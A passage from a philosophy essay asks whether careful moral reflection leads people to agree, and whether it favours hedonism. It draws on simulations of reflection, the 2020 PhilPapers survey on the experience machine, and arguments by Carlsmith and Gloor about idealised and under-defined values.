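Neither model includes conversation. Ben could tell Asha what he had decided and hear her reasons, and they might then agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that interaction accounts for much of the agreement we see. Judges follow precedent, for example, and a philosophy teacher may tell students which verdict on a case most people accept. But such agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement that people have found what they really value. If nine people accept a verdict because the tenth did, we learn little more than we would from the tenth alone. If Byrnes is right about the drive for approval, people will find it pleasant to agree with those they admire, whatever the arguments.

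The models also begin from random judgements, while real people share an evolutionary history and many childhood experiences. Almost everybody starts out thinking that pain is bad and that friends matter. We therefore can't use figures like 27% to estimate how often two real people would agree. The simulations are better evidence about the method, because they show that people can follow it correctly and still reach different conclusions.

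### What philosophers believe

Philosophers routinely compare principles with cases, so their opinions might indicate where reflection tends to lead. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers sent the PhilPapers Survey to nearly 7,700 philosophers who work or publish in English, and about 1,800 replied. Of those who answered the question about the experience machine, 77% said they would not enter it and 13% said they would. Bourget and Chalmers also asked what makes a life go well for the person living it. About half favoured an objective list, which usually includes things such as knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure. About a fifth favoured the satisfaction of desires, and about one in ten favoured hedonism.

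These answers fit poorly with blacktrance's view. If careful thought led people towards pleasure as the only value, we would expect more hedonists among those who have thought about it most. But the share of philosophers who would enter the machine is close to the 16% of students who chose Nozick's machine in Weijers's 2014 study. The comparison is rough, because the questions were worded differently and many philosophers already knew the standard argument, but it gives no sign that years of reflection make the machine more attractive.

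Selection could explain some of the result. People who think pleasure is obviously the only good may see little reason to study ethics for a living, and those who do study it learn from teachers who mostly reject hedonism. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers replied to the survey, and they may not have been typical. Most respondents also specialise in something other than ethics. Blacktrance could add that none of them has reached equilibrium. That is probably true, but nobody else has either, so blacktrance could not then cite anyone's reflection as evidence for hedonism.

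The survey also does not show that philosophers are converging on pluralism. Two people who favour an objective list may disagree about what is on it, and a view about what makes a person's own life go well does not determine what else that person values.

### Idealised values

Perhaps what matters is where people would end up if they could reflect under ideal conditions, without the haste and bias of real reflection. Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of her would value it. On this view, blacktrance's claim would be that everybody's idealised self values only pleasure.

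Carlsmith's main worry is that there are many ways to idealise someone. We could give Hannah all the relevant facts, a more vivid imagination, a calmer temper or perfectly consistent beliefs. We could also make many copies of her and let them argue until they agreed. These methods might lead to different values, and we can't choose the one that gives the right answer, because on this view there is no right answer until we have chosen a method.

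One of his examples is a novel that contains no false statements or bad arguments but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Hannah cares about other people, and learns that the book would change her too. Should her idealised self read it? She would call the change brainwashing before reading the book, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes.

In another example, which bears directly on hedonism, people who spend time in machines that produce bliss come to regard that bliss as the highest good. Blacktrance would say they had discovered something, since people know better what they like once they have tried it. Carlsmith asks how we could tell whether they had made a discovery or become addicted. Their valuing the bliss afterwards can't settle this, because they would value it in either case.

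Giving Hannah all the facts seems the least controversial way to idealise her, and it would correct some mistakes, such as wanting a puppy to be happy when it is really an unfeeling robot. But facts alone won't tell her how much friendship to give up for knowledge, and the order in which she learns them might affect what she ends up caring about. A mind that could hold every fact would also be very unlike hers. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, whose favourite world consists of light bouncing around inside tiny machines, for reasons his present self can't grasp. He would hesitate to prefer that world to one full of happy puppies just because a being that began as him prefers it.

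Lukas Gloor doubts that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, so he asks what a person who is unsure of her values could be mistaken about. One answer is that she could be wrong about her idealised values, the ones she would hold if she were perfectly wise and informed. This works if every good way of reflecting would lead her to the same values, but if different ways would lead her to different values, there may be no single set for her to be wrong about. Gloor calls such values under-defined. He thinks people partly discover their idealised values and partly have to decide them for themselves.

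Under-defined values don't always need fixing. Gloor compares morality to athletic fitness, which means different things for a marathon runner and a sprinter. A marathon runner who learns this has no reason to stop training for marathons. Likewise, a woman firmly committed to honesty and friendship needn't abandon either because someone equally thoughtful has ended up valuing only pleasure. If there were a single right answer, she would need to worry, because the disagreement would be evidence that one of them had made an error.

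Some people think it is safest to keep an open mind until reflection is over. They argue that if all good reflection leads to the same values, anyone who settles on hers early may miss them, and if it doesn't, nothing is lost by waiting. Gloor replies that this argument holds only for someone who has no firm convictions yet. A person who already cares deeply about honesty could lose that commitment by deferring to a process whose result was partly arbitrary, and by her present standards that would be a loss.

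### Moving far and moving unpredictably

In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter was reluctant to call the result of reflection "my values", because they thought reaching it would be a very aggressive operation. Others worried that reflection might be chaotic, with tiny differences at the start leading to very different results.

Large changes in values and chaotic sensitivity to small events are separate problems. Reflection could take everyone far from their present values and still bring them all to the same ones, as a good education might do for people who grew up with different prejudices. The danger would be that they no longer cared about anything they care about now. Chaos would be a problem even if nobody's values changed much, because Hannah couldn't treat her final values as a fact about her if eating a different breakfast would have led her to different ones.

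The simulations give different results on how serious the danger of chaos is. In Freivogel's simulations, people who started with similar judgements tended to finish with similar ones. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's, people who shared a starting rule drifted apart through a series of small choices. The difference probably comes from how the simulated people search. Freivogel's compare whole theories and choose the best, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter's make local repairs and never undo them. Real reflection looks more like local repair, but people can reduce the danger by revisiting their early decisions.

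As for the distance, someone in the discussion replied that a person whose present values are inconsistent can't use them to object to the change, because inconsistent values can support it as well as oppose it. That doesn't seem to follow, since a contradiction in one part of a person's values doesn't cancel the rest. Hannah may be inconsistent about how much study an evening with friends is worth and still be certain that she doesn't want to stop caring about her friends.

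Whether people should expect to agree in the end depends partly on whether moral facts exist. In their 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. If moral facts exist independently of what anyone wants, careful people might discover them, but some of them might not care about what they found. If there are no such facts, agreement would have to come from something people already share, but their starting points and ways of reflecting differ.

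Widespread agreement today may also be a poor guide to agreement at the end of reflection. A hedonist, someone who values knowledge and someone who values friendship can all support hospitals and schools, because health and literacy help with almost any aim. They would disagree much more about an ideal world, where nobody needed hospitals and people only had to decide what to do with their good health. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider whether people who never agree could still do well by bargaining. Hannah and a hedonist might each get most of what they wanted by sharing resources.

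### Which method people would endorse

Blacktrance never gave a real reason why most people would endorse the method of setting intuitions against each other. Asking which method people would endorse after reflection would be circular, because we would already need a method to decide whether they had reflected properly. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system.

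We could look for a method that people end up endorsing once they use it, but this test rules out few methods. Nora may be glad that putting a heavy weight on simplicity freed her from fussing about a historian's dates, but with a lighter weight she might think the simpler method would have made her give up something important, so she could endorse whichever method she used. Carlsmith points out that brainwashing could pass too, since the victim might come to see it as the moment when everything became clear.

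Failing the test is more informative than passing it. The commenter, for instance, gave up blacktrance's method after using it. One person's change of mind can't refute a method, but the commenter's reasons didn't depend on any disputed value. A hedonist and a pluralist can agree that the order of the cases shouldn't affect the result, so both can accept a modest test. They would reflect on the cases in several orders, with different examples and with breaks in between, and distrust any conclusion that appears only sometimes. This would rule out some accidental conclusions without assuming how many values will survive.

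Hannah could also rely on her existing views about good reasoning, perhaps that a consistent set of values is better than an inconsistent one. Carlsmith asks why a person's opinions about methods should have so much authority over everything else she cares about. If a method Hannah trusted led her to conclude that her friends were valuable only for the pleasure they gave, she could accept the conclusion or decide that the method was flawed. Goodman's advice about rules and inferences seems to apply here too, in that people can correct their methods in light of their values as well as the reverse.

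This freedom can be abused. An educated slaveholder could reject every method of reflection that threatened slavery, and say he was more certain of his right to own people than of any argument against it. Hannah can't rule out that she is doing the same with one of her own values. But she can ask whether she would still be confident in a value if she knew more about the people it affects, and whether she has any reason to keep it besides convenience. Her love for her friends would probably hold up under both questions, unlike the slaveholder's conviction. A slaveholder might reject these questions too, so they give Hannah some reassurance but don't prove to everyone that her method is right.

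Carlsmith concludes that people eventually have to decide how far to trust any method, and that no fact about what they would endorse later can settle that decision. If he is right, someone who adopts blacktrance's method and ends up valuing only pleasure has partly chosen that result. She may be content with it, but she can't assume that she valued only pleasure before she began.
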